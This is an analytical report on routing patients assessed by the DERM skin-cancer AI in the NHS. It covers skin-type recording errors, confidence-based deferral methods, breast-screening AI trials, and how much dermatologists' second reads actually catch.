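The angle can't yet be calculated reliably from the photographs that DERM already receives. Weir and colleagues found almost no agreement between angles taken from lesion images and those from the colorimeter, with intraclass correlations between 0.00 and 0.19. A service would therefore have to buy a colorimeter and measure each patient. It would also need a cut-off, and the usual categories are a poor basis for separating brown skin from black because they come from more than 35,000 measurements of people of European ancestry.

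The Monk scale is cheaper and, unlike the Fitzpatrick scale, describes skin colour directly. It may also be better at revealing problems with an AI. Weir and colleagues ran a different melanoma classifier on harmless lesions and found higher risk scores on Monk shades 8 and 9. Differences between skin tones were clearer on the Monk scale than across Fitzpatrick types. However, their raters all shared one cultural background, and cultural background is known to influence Monk ratings. NICE also has not said which shades would count as black or brown skin.

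Where the hospital already records ethnicity, using it requires no extra data collection. Skin Analytics told NICE that 3.3% of patients on the urgent pathway are Black or Asian and that 3.5% of patients in DERM services have type 5 or 6 skin. The percentages are similar, but the groups differ because "Asian" includes people with very light and very dark skin, and some people with brown skin are neither Black nor Asian. Ethnicity is therefore more useful for checking recorded skin types than for replacing them.

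### The dispute over spectrophotometry

NICE's clinical experts advised that studies of DERM should replace the Fitzpatrick scale with spectrophotometry because it measures melanin more accurately. All five respondents who commented on this in the consultation had reservations. The University of Birmingham team accepted that the scale was not ideal, but called it the standard for comparison and thought any change should come from a wider initiative. Another respondent objected that clinics don't routinely use spectrophotometers, so requiring them would rule out research in ordinary practice and mean that someone had to commission a special study. Skin Analytics thought it might be unethical to withhold DERM while researchers collected the readings, and proposed adding them once a suitable device existed.

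A clinician at a hospital using DERM wrote more bluntly that the NHS would never get enough data this way, because the instruments are rare outside research and there are no agreed parameters. NHS England was the most receptive. It offered to help services use spectrophotometry to decide more accurately which patients need the extra check, but opposed making spectrophotometry a condition of using DERM.

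NICE answered all five by repeating its experts' advice, and kept that advice in the May 2025 guidance. It revised the passage in March 2026 "in line with feedback on clinical practice", according to its *Update information*. The evidence plan calls for ethnicity and Fitzpatrick type "or other validated classification scale", so a hospital may measure skin colour with an instrument but doesn't have to.

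The objectors were right to oppose a universal requirement, since 25 trusts could not have started measuring every patient at once. Their arguments are weaker against measuring a sample. A few hospitals with diverse populations could take colorimeter readings from several hundred patients and compare them with the skin types that staff entered. This would give the missing error rate without delaying anyone's care.

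### What a recording error does

If the company's figure of 3.5% is right, 3,500 of every 100,000 patients have type 5 or 6 skin. If staff record a tenth of them as having lighter skin, the rule no longer covers those 350 patients. A dermatologist would still see the lesions that DERM flags, but if DERM clears 30% of the 350 patients, about 105 go home without the review they should have had. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates, including 35%, which is close to the share of blank fields in Birmingham's later period.

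| Share of types 5 and 6 recorded as lighter or left blank | Patients the rule no longer covers | Discharged with no clinician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 175 | about 50 |
| 10% | 350 | about 105 |
| 35% | 1,225 | about 370 |

Few of these 350 patients would have cancer: one or two at the national rate for Black and Asian patients (0.4%), or about five based on DERM's own count of 27 cancers in 1,981 lesions. If there were five, DERM would miss fewer than one on average even at a sensitivity of 87%, the pessimistic figure used earlier, and might miss two at an error rate of 35%.

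The opposite mistake, recording a lighter-skinned patient as type 5 or 6, gives the patient an unnecessary check and can make the evidence on dark skin unreliable. If staff do this for 1% of the 96,500 lighter-skinned patients, they add 965 people to the group and about 290 second reads. If they also record a tenth of the patients with type 5 or 6 skin as lighter, 3,150 of those patients remain in the group, and at the national rate about 13 of them have cancer. At the 6.6% rate for white patients, about 64 of the 965 would have cancer. Five in six of the cancers recorded as "on dark skin" would then be on light skin, and DERM's sensitivity for the group would mostly reflect how well it works on white patients.

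That example is extreme, since staff are much more likely to misjudge type 4 than type 1, and cancer is probably rarer in type 4 than among white patients generally. If 2% of the 965 had cancer, they would still contribute 19 cancers, three-fifths of the total. The same problem could affect the 27 cancers in the company's existing record. To correct it, someone other than the photographer should confirm the skin type of every patient whose cancer counts towards the evidence on types 5 and 6. There are so few of these patients that checking them all would take little work.

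### Type 4

Most recording errors that affect whom the rule covers are likely to involve type 4, which lies just outside it. In Birmingham, staff recorded 259 lesions on type 4 skin and 71 on type 5. If a tenth of the type 4 entries should have been type 5, the group covered by the rule would grow from 88 lesions to 114.

A service could also review type 4. That would remove the difficult boundary between types 4 and 5 and address the thinner evidence on type 4, but it would create a new boundary between types 3 and 4. In Birmingham, it would also have raised the share of lesions covered from 2.6% to 10.2% of those with a recorded type. A more modest policy is to tell photographers to enter the darker type whenever they hesitate between 4 and 5, and to mark the entry as uncertain. The patient then gets the review, and analysts can exclude the case when they estimate DERM's accuracy.

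### Two ways to trigger the review

NHS England's proposed dual pathway sends a dermatologist all images of patients with type 5 or 6 skin. The Skin Analytics platform has a narrower trigger, which selects only those of these patients whom DERM would otherwise discharge.

Under both arrangements, a clinician assesses every correctly recorded patient, because anyone with a non-benign label sees a dermatologist anyway. Both also add about the same amount of work. DERM flags 2,450 of the 3,500 patients in the example and clears 1,050, and only those 1,050 need a read that autonomous use would have avoided.

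That makes the company's figure of "around 2-4% of patients" puzzling. If people with type 5 or 6 skin make up 3.5% of patients and DERM clears 30% of them, the narrow trigger should send about 1% of all patients to a clinician. To reach even 2%, DERM would have to clear 57% of the group. The company's figure fits the whole group much better than the part of it that the platform reroutes.

The triggers differ more in the data they yield. Under the narrow one, the dermatologist knows that DERM has labelled every case in the queue benign. A clinic that receives all the images can hide DERM's label until the dermatologist has made a decision. The hospital then has two independent opinions on each patient, and can count the cancers that each caught and the other would have missed. This would begin to fill the gap in evidence about dermatologists' own accuracy on dark skin. The narrow trigger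 can supply some of this evidence if the hospital links the second reads to its ordinary reviews of flagged cases, but different people with different information may have done the two sets of reads.

On the other hand, the narrow trigger is automatic, so a busy clinic doesn't have to remember to forward images, though the settings must be correct. Daly, the company's chief executive, writes in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* that the platform "enables" the additional review, so a hospital should confirm that the function is switched on. Neither trigger helps a patient whose skin type is recorded wrongly or not at all.

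### Checks that reveal a failing rule

The simplest check is to measure the share of patients with no recorded skin type by clinic, month and member of staff. Better still, the software can block a case from being submitted until someone records the skin type. If that isn't possible, the hospital can protect patients by sending every case with a missing skin type to a clinician, and the extra work gives it a reason to improve its records.

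A hospital should also compare its recorded share of patients with skin types 5 and 6 to the share it expects locally. The national figure of 3.5% is a poor guide for any one place, because the recorded share was 0.4% in West Suffolk and 3.6% in Birmingham's later period. The ethnicity of the patients GPs refer is a better basis for the estimate than the census, because people from groups that rarely get skin cancer are referred less often. A clinic that expects 3.5% and sees 1,000 patients in a month should record about 35 with type 5 or 6 skin, and chance alone would seldom take the count below 23.

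Individual entries can be wrong even when the totals look right, so the hospital should also compare each patient's recorded skin type with their ethnicity. A Black patient recorded as type 2 should be checked again, especially if DERM has already discharged them. To measure how often staff disagree about types 4 and 5, a colleague can reassess the skin type of a sample of patients in the clinic without seeing the original entry.

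Finally, the hospital should check its discharge letters against its second reads. Every patient with type 5 or 6 skin who had a benign label should have a clinician's decision dated before the letter, and any exception is worth investigating. Outsiders can't make these checks from the figures the company has published so far, because McLauchlan and colleagues report on 150,854 patients without dividing the results by skin type. If 3.5% of those patients had type 5 or 6 skin, that would be about 5,300 people.

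## Routing uncertain, unreadable and out-of-scope cases

The skin-type rule covers about 3.5% of patients. Far more patients reach a clinician for reasons unrelated to skin colour. About a quarter of lesions lie outside DERM's intended use, and some photographs are too dark or blurred to analyse. A service could also send a clinician the cases in which the AI came close to giving a different answer. DERM has no such option, but researchers have tested the idea in breast screening. Using it in place of the skin-type rule would be unsafe, because an AI can give a wrong answer with high confidence for the kind of patient it had little data on.

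### Lesions outside the intended use

According to Thomas and colleagues, the photographer or healthcare assistant at Birmingham and West Suffolk decided whether DERM could assess a lesion. Besides the body sites and hidden lesions mentioned earlier, Skin Analytics' current instructions exclude patients under 18, ulcerated or previously biopsied lesions, and conditions such as eczema where nobody suspects cancer. The two hospitals also excluded lesions wider than the 15 mm lens. DERM version 5.0 can assess these from ordinary close-up photographs, although the company expects more false alarms with those images.

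Excluded patients at the two hospitals stayed on the urgent pathway, and a consultant reviewed their photographs. But Walton and colleagues describe teledermatology as unsuitable for palms, soles, the scalp and intimate areas, and for people with multiple lesions, so those patients need an appointment in person. NICE reports that the company assumed in its economic model that 81% of people could have a DERM assessment and 90% could have teledermatology. If everyone in the 81% is also in the 90%, a dermatologist could work from photographs for about half of the patients DERM excludes (9 of every 19).

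A routing mistake can lead to a wrong discharge. DERM's automatic checks cover the type of photograph, whether it shows skin, and whether it is sharp and bright enough. They do not cover the part of the body, so a good photograph of a mole on the sole could pass and be classified as benign. The published accuracy figures would not apply to that patient, because the studies excluded such lesions. Walton and colleagues think excluding some of these lesions probably improved DERM's measured performance significantly.

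A checklist cannot exclude patients for a disease that nobody has diagnosed yet. Thomas and colleagues found 19 rare skin cancers, such as sarcomas and lymphomas, among the lesions that DERM had assessed. DERM labelled 16 of them as melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, so those patients still reached a dermatologist. It labelled the other three as benign. Two were deposits of melanoma under the skin that were not visible on the surface, and reviewers later concluded that they had not been suitable for the service. The third was a lymphoma that was visible on the skin. Skin Analytics warns that DERM does not screen for rare cancers such as Merkel cell carcinoma, but DERM will still give such a cancer one of its seven labels.

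DERM's algorithm also uses only the photograph, even though the platform may record the patient's age and whether the lesion has changed. A hospital could therefore let staff send a case to a dermatologist regardless of DERM's label, for example when the patient reports that the lesion is growing quickly.

### Unreadable photographs

DERM first checks that every photograph shows skin and is of the expected type, either dermoscopic (taken through a magnifying lens) or macroscopic (an ordinary close-up). It then rejects photographs that are too blurred or too dark, and analyses the rest. In a service that submits both types, DERM combines the dermoscopic photograph with at least two usable macroscopic ones. If fewer than two macroscopic photographs pass, it uses only the dermoscopic one. If the dermoscopic photograph fails, DERM stops, even if the macroscopic ones pass.

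When a photograph is rejected, staff see an error message. Skin Analytics tells them to retake the photograph, but warns that lesions on an ear or over a bone may never come out sharp enough. A service needs a limit, such as two retakes, after which the patient goes to a dermatologist. Without a limit, staff may keep trying until a poor photograph happens to pass. The service should also count failures by skin type, since a check for darkness might reject dark skin more often than light skin.

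The photographer has to prevent many problems that the automatic checks do not cover. The instructions forbid immersion fluid, rulers, stickers and pen marks, which can all affect the result, but the listed checks do not test for them. A routine audit found that staff at Birmingham and West Suffolk had taken a few photographs with an unapproved lens.

DERM can give different answers for the same lesion depending on the camera used. *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, a 2023 study of DERM, found only moderate agreement between its outputs for photographs from different cameras. Skin Analytics' summary of the study reports that DERM scored 88.9% and 88.5% with two iPhone models, and 84.9% with a Samsung phone, at telling squamous cell carcinoma from other biopsied lesions. On this measure, 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

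Eye screening offers an older example of sending patients with unreadable images to a specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist. Staff at ten American primary care clinics photographed the retinas of 900 people with diabetes. The software gave a result for about 96% of participants, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The rest needed a specialist's examination, and disease may have made some of their images unreadable, because a cataract or bleeding inside the eye can blur the picture. Similarly, skin ulceration rules out a DERM assessment but can be a sign of cancer, so excluded patients should not have to wait longer than the others.

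### How DERM handles doubtful cases

DERM does not display "uncertain" as a result, and its settings instead favour the more dangerous diagnosis. Each condition has its own threshold, which Skin Analytics sets to meet the sensitivity targets given earlier. A lesion that crosses the threshold for a more serious condition gets that label even if a harmless diagnosis is more likely. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, DERM labels a lesion melanoma because it crosses the melanoma threshold, although it is probably a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth.

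Suppose the melanoma threshold is 0.05 (an invented figure) and a lesion scores 0.80 for seborrhoeic keratosis and 0.06 for melanoma. DERM would return "possible melanoma", and a dermatologist would see the case. If the melanoma score were 0.04 and no other threshold were met, DERM would label the same lesion benign. Many doubtful cases therefore already reach a dermatologist, though this also produces false alarms. But a lesion that scores just below a threshold gets the same benign label as one that scores close to zero.

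The words "possible" and "probable" in DERM's labels don't show how doubtful an individual case is either. DERM uses "probable" for a type of lesion if more than 30% of the lesions it gives that label turn out to have the condition, and "possible" if fewer do, so every lesion with the same label gets the same word.

In the pathway that Walton and colleagues describe, a human second reader who is unsure whether a lesion is benign passes the images to a hospital dermatologist. Similarly, a clinician could review the cases DERM classed as benign that came closest to a threshold. If DERM clears 3,000 of 10,000 patients, reviewing the closest tenth of those would take 300 reads. This would catch missed cancers only if they tend to fall near a threshold. Skin Analytics could check this, since its figures for all skin types include 100 missed cancers.

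### Selective prediction

Computer scientists call this approach selective prediction or selective classification: the AI decides a case if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise a person decides. The idea goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. For an AI choosing between two labels, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, define confidence as

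c(x) = ½ log( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the probability that the AI gives to its chosen label. Confidence is zero when p is 50% and rises as p approaches 100%.

Two numbers describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of cases that the AI decides, and selective risk is its error rate among those cases. In the notation of *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025),

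coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(h(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

E is the average over all cases. X is the photograph, Y is the true diagnosis, and h(X) is the AI's label. The loss ℓ is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right, and g(X) is 1 if the AI decides the case and 0 if a person does.

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 imaginary lesions. For simplicity, it sets the threshold on p itself.

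| Threshold on p | Cases the AI decides | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 100% | 8% |
| 80% | 700 | 21 | 70% | 3% |
| 95% | 400 | 4 | 40% | 1% |

At the highest threshold the AI makes few errors, but clinicians have to read 600 cases, including 76 that the AI would have got wrong. Selective risk counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed cancer, so a service that lets an AI discharge patients also needs to know what share of all cancers the AI clears with high confidence.

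### Learning to defer, conformal prediction and unfamiliar images

A confidence threshold takes no account of how good the clinician is. Learning to defer adds an estimate of the clinician's own errors. In a simple version, the AI hands over a case when

P(AI is wrong | x) > P(clinician is wrong | x) + c

where x is the case and c is the cost of the clinician's time, measured on the same scale as an error. If the AI has a 10% chance of being wrong and the clinician a 2% chance, the clinician gets the case as long as c is below 8%. If the clinician's chance of error is 12%, the AI keeps the case, although its own confidence is the same.

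This rule gives the lowest average cost if both estimates are right, but it guarantees nothing for any particular group. To make the estimates, developers need past cases with both a clinician's opinion and a true diagnosis, and future patients and clinicians must resemble those in the past cases. Neither estimate is reliable for dark skin, because DERM's record contains 27 cancers in dark skin and Skin Analytics told NICE that no such figures exist for dermatologists.

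Conformal prediction comes with a guarantee. It gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses, and a service could discharge only those whose set contains nothing but "benign". To build the sets, a hospital needs *n* lesions with known diagnoses that the developers did not use to train the AI. For each lesion, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the AI gave to the true diagnosis, so a higher number means a worse error. It sorts these numbers from low to high and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as q, where α is the error rate it will accept. A new patient's set contains every diagnosis for which 1 minus the AI's probability is no more than q.

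The set will then include the true diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − α, however poor the AI's probabilities are. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which holds if the new patient and the earlier ones are random draws from the same population. The guaranteed probability is also an average over all patients. Suppose 97% of patients have lighter skin. If the sets include the true diagnosis for 91% of them but only 60% of the other patients, the overall figure is still 90%.

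A hospital could get a guarantee for patients with dark skin by using only cancers on dark skin to calculate q. But the position in the sorted list cannot be higher than *n*, so α cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1). With 27 cancers the minimum is 3.6%, which is just low enough for a 95% guarantee. If about five of the 27 were melanomas, as estimated earlier, the minimum for a separate melanoma guarantee would be 16.7%. The method could then guarantee 95% only by including melanoma in every patient's set, which would send every patient to a clinician. Avoiding this would take at least 19 melanomas.

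Even the guarantee based on 27 cancers is weaker than it sounds, because it averages over all the samples of 27 the hospital might have drawn. With any one sample, there is a 2.5% chance that the true sensitivity is below 87%, the same limit as in the simpler calculation earlier. Thomas and colleagues mention conformal prediction as a possible future way for DERM to show several diagnoses.

Out-of-distribution detection measures how much a photograph differs from those used in training and sends the most unusual ones to a clinician. DERM's check that a photograph shows skin is a simple form of this. Developers often set the cut-off so that it rejects a small share of ordinary pictures, such as 5%. This limits false alarms as long as ordinary pictures stay the same, but it does not guarantee a limit on how many unusual ones get through.

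A more sophisticated detector might have caught the lymphoma that DERM classified as benign, but it would be a poor way to find patients with dark skin. If it responds strongly to colour, it will flag most of them, though their recorded skin type identifies them more directly. Otherwise it will leave most of them unflagged, which is not evidence that DERM is accurate for them.

### Tests in breast screening

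The large tests of this kind of routing come from breast screening, where two radiologists usually read each scan. Dermatology seems to have no comparable test.

The early studies tested AI on old scans. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig and colleagues (2022) let an AI decide the 63% of scans in an outside dataset on which it was most confident. Compared with a radiologist working alone, sensitivity rose by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) published CoDoC, a learning-to-defer method that uses past cases to determine when the AI's opinion is more reliable than the clinician's. On British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading, with no more missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

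*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a similar strategy that a Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom tested on 41,469 scans from 15,522 women. The AI gave each scan a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty, because neural networks tend to be overconfident and the probability alone is not always reliable. The researchers chose the thresholds using scans from half of the women and tested them on the other half. The AI decided 38% of the scans, and two radiologists read the rest.

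The strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 scans, against 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and recalled almost the same number of women. The AI scored 96% on the scans it was certain about and 87% on the others, on a measure where 50% is chance, so its uncertainty was informative. Of the cancers that radiologists had found, the AI would have confidently cleared one, an early cancer in a 52-year-old woman. Uncertain results were more common in younger women with dense breasts.

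Later trials have mostly used the AI's risk estimate to decide who reads a scan. A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot (abstract carried by France's Institut national du cancer) is the closest to DERM's autonomous use, because in its AI pathway no radiologist read the scans classed as low risk. It included 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. Every scan also had ordinary double reading, so cancers that the AI had cleared could still be found. The AI pathway reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It found about 15% more cancers and recalled about 15% more women, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

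A larger Swedish trial kept a radiologist on every scan. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary double reading or to a pathway in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists read the scan. The AI pathway took 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared in the two years after screening with AI, compared with 1.76 without it. These results are good evidence for replacing one of the two radiologists, but they don't show that a service can remove both.

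The NHS is similarly cautious with breast scans. It began a trial of AI with nearly 700,000 women in November 2026, and NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says a specialist will still see every scan.

Results from one service may not hold in another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, puts the average score of AI working alone at 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In a new screening programme, the score could be expected to fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. The review found too little evidence for AI to replace radiologists, and it still lists testing across ethnic groups as a priority.

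High percentages can also be misleading. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6% for an AI that shows how reliable its reading is. The negative predictive value means little without knowing how common cancer was in the sample. Marking every Dutch scan as cancer-free would have given a value above 99%.

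### Why confidence cannot replace the skin-type rule

The breast studies show that confidence can separate easy cases from hard ones when averaged over all patients. Jones and colleagues tested whether this also holds within groups. They trained standard models on five large datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a misleading clue often accompanies the right answer. In one dataset, of 156,848 chest X-rays, the model had to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

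The researchers gradually raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy on the cases the model still decided. Average accuracy rose in all five collections, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained much less. On a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy for that group rose from 65% to 75% when the model decided only half of the cases. Accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the worst group's error rate went from one and a half times the next-worst group's to five times. On a task that involved identifying hair colour in photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose, so the model was more likely to be wrong about these people when it was more confident.

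Jones and colleagues also explain mathematically when this happens. If a model is wrong about more than half of a group, and its confidence follows a common bell-like pattern, discarding the least confident cases removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Even when discarding cases improves a group's accuracy, that group can fall further behind the others.

A service could easily overlook this. Suppose an AI assesses 9,700 patients with lighter skin and 300 with darker skin. It misdiagnoses 5% of the lighter-skinned patients, mostly with low confidence. It misdiagnoses 20% of the darker-skinned patients, and for them its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. The service sends low-confidence cases to clinicians.

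| Group | Errors with no threshold | Cases the AI still decides | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 485 of 9,700 (5%) | 6,700 | 85 (1.3%) |
| Darker skin | 60 of 300 (20%) | 240 | 48 (20%) |
| Everyone | 545 of 10,000 (5.5%) | 6,940 | 133 (1.9%) |

The overall error rate falls by almost two-thirds, but patients with darker skin get no benefit. The AI's error rate for them is now about 16 times that for everyone else, up from four times. The AI also decides a larger share of their cases (80%, against 69%).

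AI in general may be less accurate on dark skin. In tests of skin lesion classifiers, *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) found that accuracy tended to be higher for skin colours with more training images. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) compared four neural networks and found that sensitivity differed by 9 to 26 percentage points across three bands of skin colour. With six bands the gaps were 15 to 35 points, though the increase could partly reflect chance because the groups were smaller.

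None of these experiments involved DERM, which may be more cautious on dark skin, given its low clearance rate there. An AI can also have low confidence about a group it has little data on. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so a confidence threshold would send these patients to clinicians more often, and they would have to wait more often. The 27 cancers can't show whether DERM's confidence would be low when it misses a cancer on dark skin, because it flagged all of them.

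The proposed technical remedies need the same missing data. Jones and colleagues retrained their models to do as well as possible on the worst-performing group, and a higher threshold then improved accuracy for every group. This retraining requires a record of each training example's group and, in practice, enough examples from each group. Another option is to set a separate threshold for each skin type. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025) notes that using separate thresholds to raise sensitivity for an under-served group often causes more false alarms for that group.

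*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes that a model withhold a decision only if there is enough evidence to reject every fixed answer for a subgroup. A group with very little data would rarely meet that test, so the model would keep deciding its cases. The NHS rule, by contrast, sends a group's cases to a clinician when there is little evidence.

A hospital could still use both kinds of routing. A clinician would review every patient with type 5 or 6 skin, whatever DERM's scores, and any other patient whose benign result was close to a threshold.

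## What the clinician's review catches and misses

Sending a case to a clinician protects the patient only if the clinician notices a cancer that DERM has labelled benign. In the largest independent evaluation, second readers disagreed with DERM in more than a third of cases and found about one cancer in every 300. Nobody has measured how well they do on dark skin.

### How hospitals set up a second read

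Either the hospital's dermatologists or the company's can do the review. A diagram in NICE's committee papers shows a dermatologist "paid by SkinAnalytics" sorting the cases DERM labels benign into confirmed and uncertain ones. Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) describes the review as optional and the reviewer as a UK consultant contracted by the company. For patients with type 5 or 6 skin, NHS England wants the hospital's own teledermatology clinic to do the review. NHS England also told NICE that temporary reviews at new sites might need many more reviewers than the company's in-house service has.

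The company's readers have a conflict of interest, because Skin Analytics sells autonomous discharge and each overturn weakens the argument for it. When a reader agrees with DERM, the result also usually becomes the recorded diagnosis, which improves DERM's measured accuracy. But the company has reasons to favour overturning too, since a missed melanoma would damage it and the hospital does the extra work after an overturn. The high overturn rates reported below suggest that company readers do not simply approve DERM's results. Those rates can't rule out bias in the few decisions that involved a cancer, though, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of company and NHS readers on the same cases. A hospital that uses company readers could have one of its own dermatologists re-read a sample.

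Thomas and colleagues report that at Birmingham and West Suffolk, the company's reader reviewed each case within 48 hours, using the patient's clinical information and smartphone photographs. Some patients also had digital SLR photographs, but only the hospital dermatologists could see those. A reader who wanted a better picture had to overturn DERM's result, which sent the case to a hospital dermatologist. In the hospital clinic that NHS England prefers, one dermatologist can look at all the pictures and book a biopsy directly.

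Poor photographs can undermine either arrangement. In a Leicestershire survey described by Walton and colleagues, only 33% of consultants felt confident reviewing images from the community hubs, and 17% agreed that the company's dermatologist did not need to check the benign results. The survey's response rate is unknown.

### How many cancers the reviews find

Unity Insights and University of Surrey evaluated DERM in 9,649 patients at four NHS sites between February 2022 and April 2023. According to NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, second readers overturned 754 (36%) of the discharges that DERM proposed. Hospital dermatologists then discharged 307 of these patients (41%). The 754 cases included seven cancers, most of them low-risk basal cell carcinomas.

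If 754 is 36% of the total, the readers reviewed about 2,100 cases. Finding one cancer took about 300 second reads and 108 extra assessments by a hospital dermatologist, and 44 of those 108 patients were then discharged. With only seven cancers, the true number of reads per cancer could plausibly be from 150 to 750. At most three of the seven were not low-risk basal cell carcinomas, so finding each of those took at least 700 reads on average.

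The evaluators described the readers as risk averse and found no sign of wrong discharges among patients who returned within six months. This is a weak check because many basal cell carcinomas grow slowly, and a patient may return later or go elsewhere.

Thomas and colleagues give separate counts for two hospitals and two versions of DERM.

| Hospital and version of DERM | Second reads | Overturned | Then discharged by the hospital | Cancers found |
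|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, old | 1,393 | 502 (36%) | 197 | 11 |
| West Suffolk, old | 168 | 81 (48%) | 9 | 1 |
| Birmingham, new | 1,486 | 588 (40%) | 232 | 0 |
| West Suffolk, new | 297 | 146 (49%) | 38 | 0 |

NICE summarises these overturn rates as 40% to 50%. Readers found one cancer for every 130 reads with the old version and none in 1,783 reads with the new one. Thomas and colleagues concluded that hospitals could safely stop the second read for low-risk lesions. All six authors were employees or advisers of Skin Analytics, which funded the study, helped design and analyse it, and took part in the decision to publish.

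The zero may partly reflect missing diagnoses. In a published commentary on the study, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) calculated the share of patients with a recorded skin cancer in each period. It fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. Changing the software should not affect how many patients have cancer. The commentary suggests that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result when the researchers counted.

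If readers had found cancers at the old rate, the 734 overturned cases in the second period would have included about 15. Losing half of those diagnoses to a general backlog would still leave seven or eight, so a backlog can't easily explain a count of zero. Patients whom DERM had labelled benign may have waited longer than others for a biopsy, or the new version may have missed fewer cancers. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is a poor basis for ending the review.

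### How reliable is the 98% estimate?

A second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, according to an estimate that NICE took from the York team. The estimate rests on Leicestershire data collected by the consultancy Edge Health. The published report by Walton and colleagues omits the numbers of lesions and cancers as confidential, so outsiders cannot check the calculation.

The reference standard is also weak. When a reader agreed with DERM, the patient went home without a biopsy, and the analysis assumed the dermatologist was right. The same applied when a reader overturned DERM but the hospital dermatologist judged the lesion benign. Walton and colleagues call the accuracy of the full pathway "largely unknown".

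Suppose there are 1,000 known cancers. DERM flags 950, the reader catches 30, and the other 20 are found later. The reader has caught 60% of DERM's known misses. If another 20 cancers are never found, DERM's true sensitivity is 93% and the pathway's is 96%. The reader still adds about three percentage points of sensitivity, but has caught only 43% of all DERM's misses.

Those percentages should be compared with the overturn rate. A reader who overturned 36% of cases at random would, on average, catch 36% of the cancers that DERM had missed. Catching 60% is clearly better than that, but 43% is only slightly better. Any report of how many cancers readers catch should therefore include their overturn rate.

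### What happens to discharges when the review ends

Reviews keep many patients in care who would otherwise be discharged. *Evidence-Based Evolution*, an undated slide presentation by Dovey, Skin Analytics' commercial director, compares discharge rates at two trusts.

| Trust | Teledermatology alone | DERM with a second read | Autonomous DERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea and Westminster | 31% | 48% | 58% |
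| West Suffolk | not given | 11% | 22% |

The presentation does not define the rates, and they seem to measure different things. In the published figures for West Suffolk, DERM's new version cleared about 21% of all patients, and second readers discharged 10.7%. These figures almost exactly match the rates on the slide. Hospital dermatologists then discharged another 2.7% after second readers had overturned DERM's decision, so the review reduced discharges by about eight percentage points, not eleven.

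The 58% at Chelsea and Westminster probably includes patients whom hospital dermatologists discharged after DERM flagged them. A clinician at what appears to be the same trust told NICE that 37% of cases were suitable for discharge without a clinician's review. The slides also don't show whether the compared groups had similar patients or used the same version of DERM, so the review may not explain the whole ten-point difference.

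The effect is much smaller if clinicians review only patients with type 5 or 6 skin. They make up about 300 of every 10,000 patients, so a ten-point difference would mean 30 fewer discharges. Some of those 30 patients may need treatment for a harmless but troublesome lesion. Others will have an appointment they do not need.

### How accurate are dermatologists on dark skin?

Skin Analytics knows of no figures for dermatologists' accuracy on dark skin, so it pointed NICE to these patients' worse outcomes instead. According to national data the company cited, 67.3% of white patients with skin cancer are diagnosed through the urgent pathway, compared with 60.6% of Asian patients and 48.9% of Black patients. Doctors diagnose 86% of melanomas in Asian patients and 79% in Black patients at an early stage, compared with at least 94% in other groups.

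These figures show that the health service does worse for Black and Asian patients, but they are weak evidence about second readers. A GP chooses between an urgent and a routine referral before any dermatologist sees a photograph. Diagnosis can also be late because the patient sought help late, or because the melanoma is on the sole of the foot, which DERM does not assess.

Two experiments from outside the NHS provide more direct evidence. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) used 656 photographs of lesions with a biopsy diagnosis. The AI tools it tested and the dermatologists who labelled the photographs were all less accurate on dark skin. Developers often train AI on dermatologists' labels, so the AI can learn the dermatologists' mistakes.

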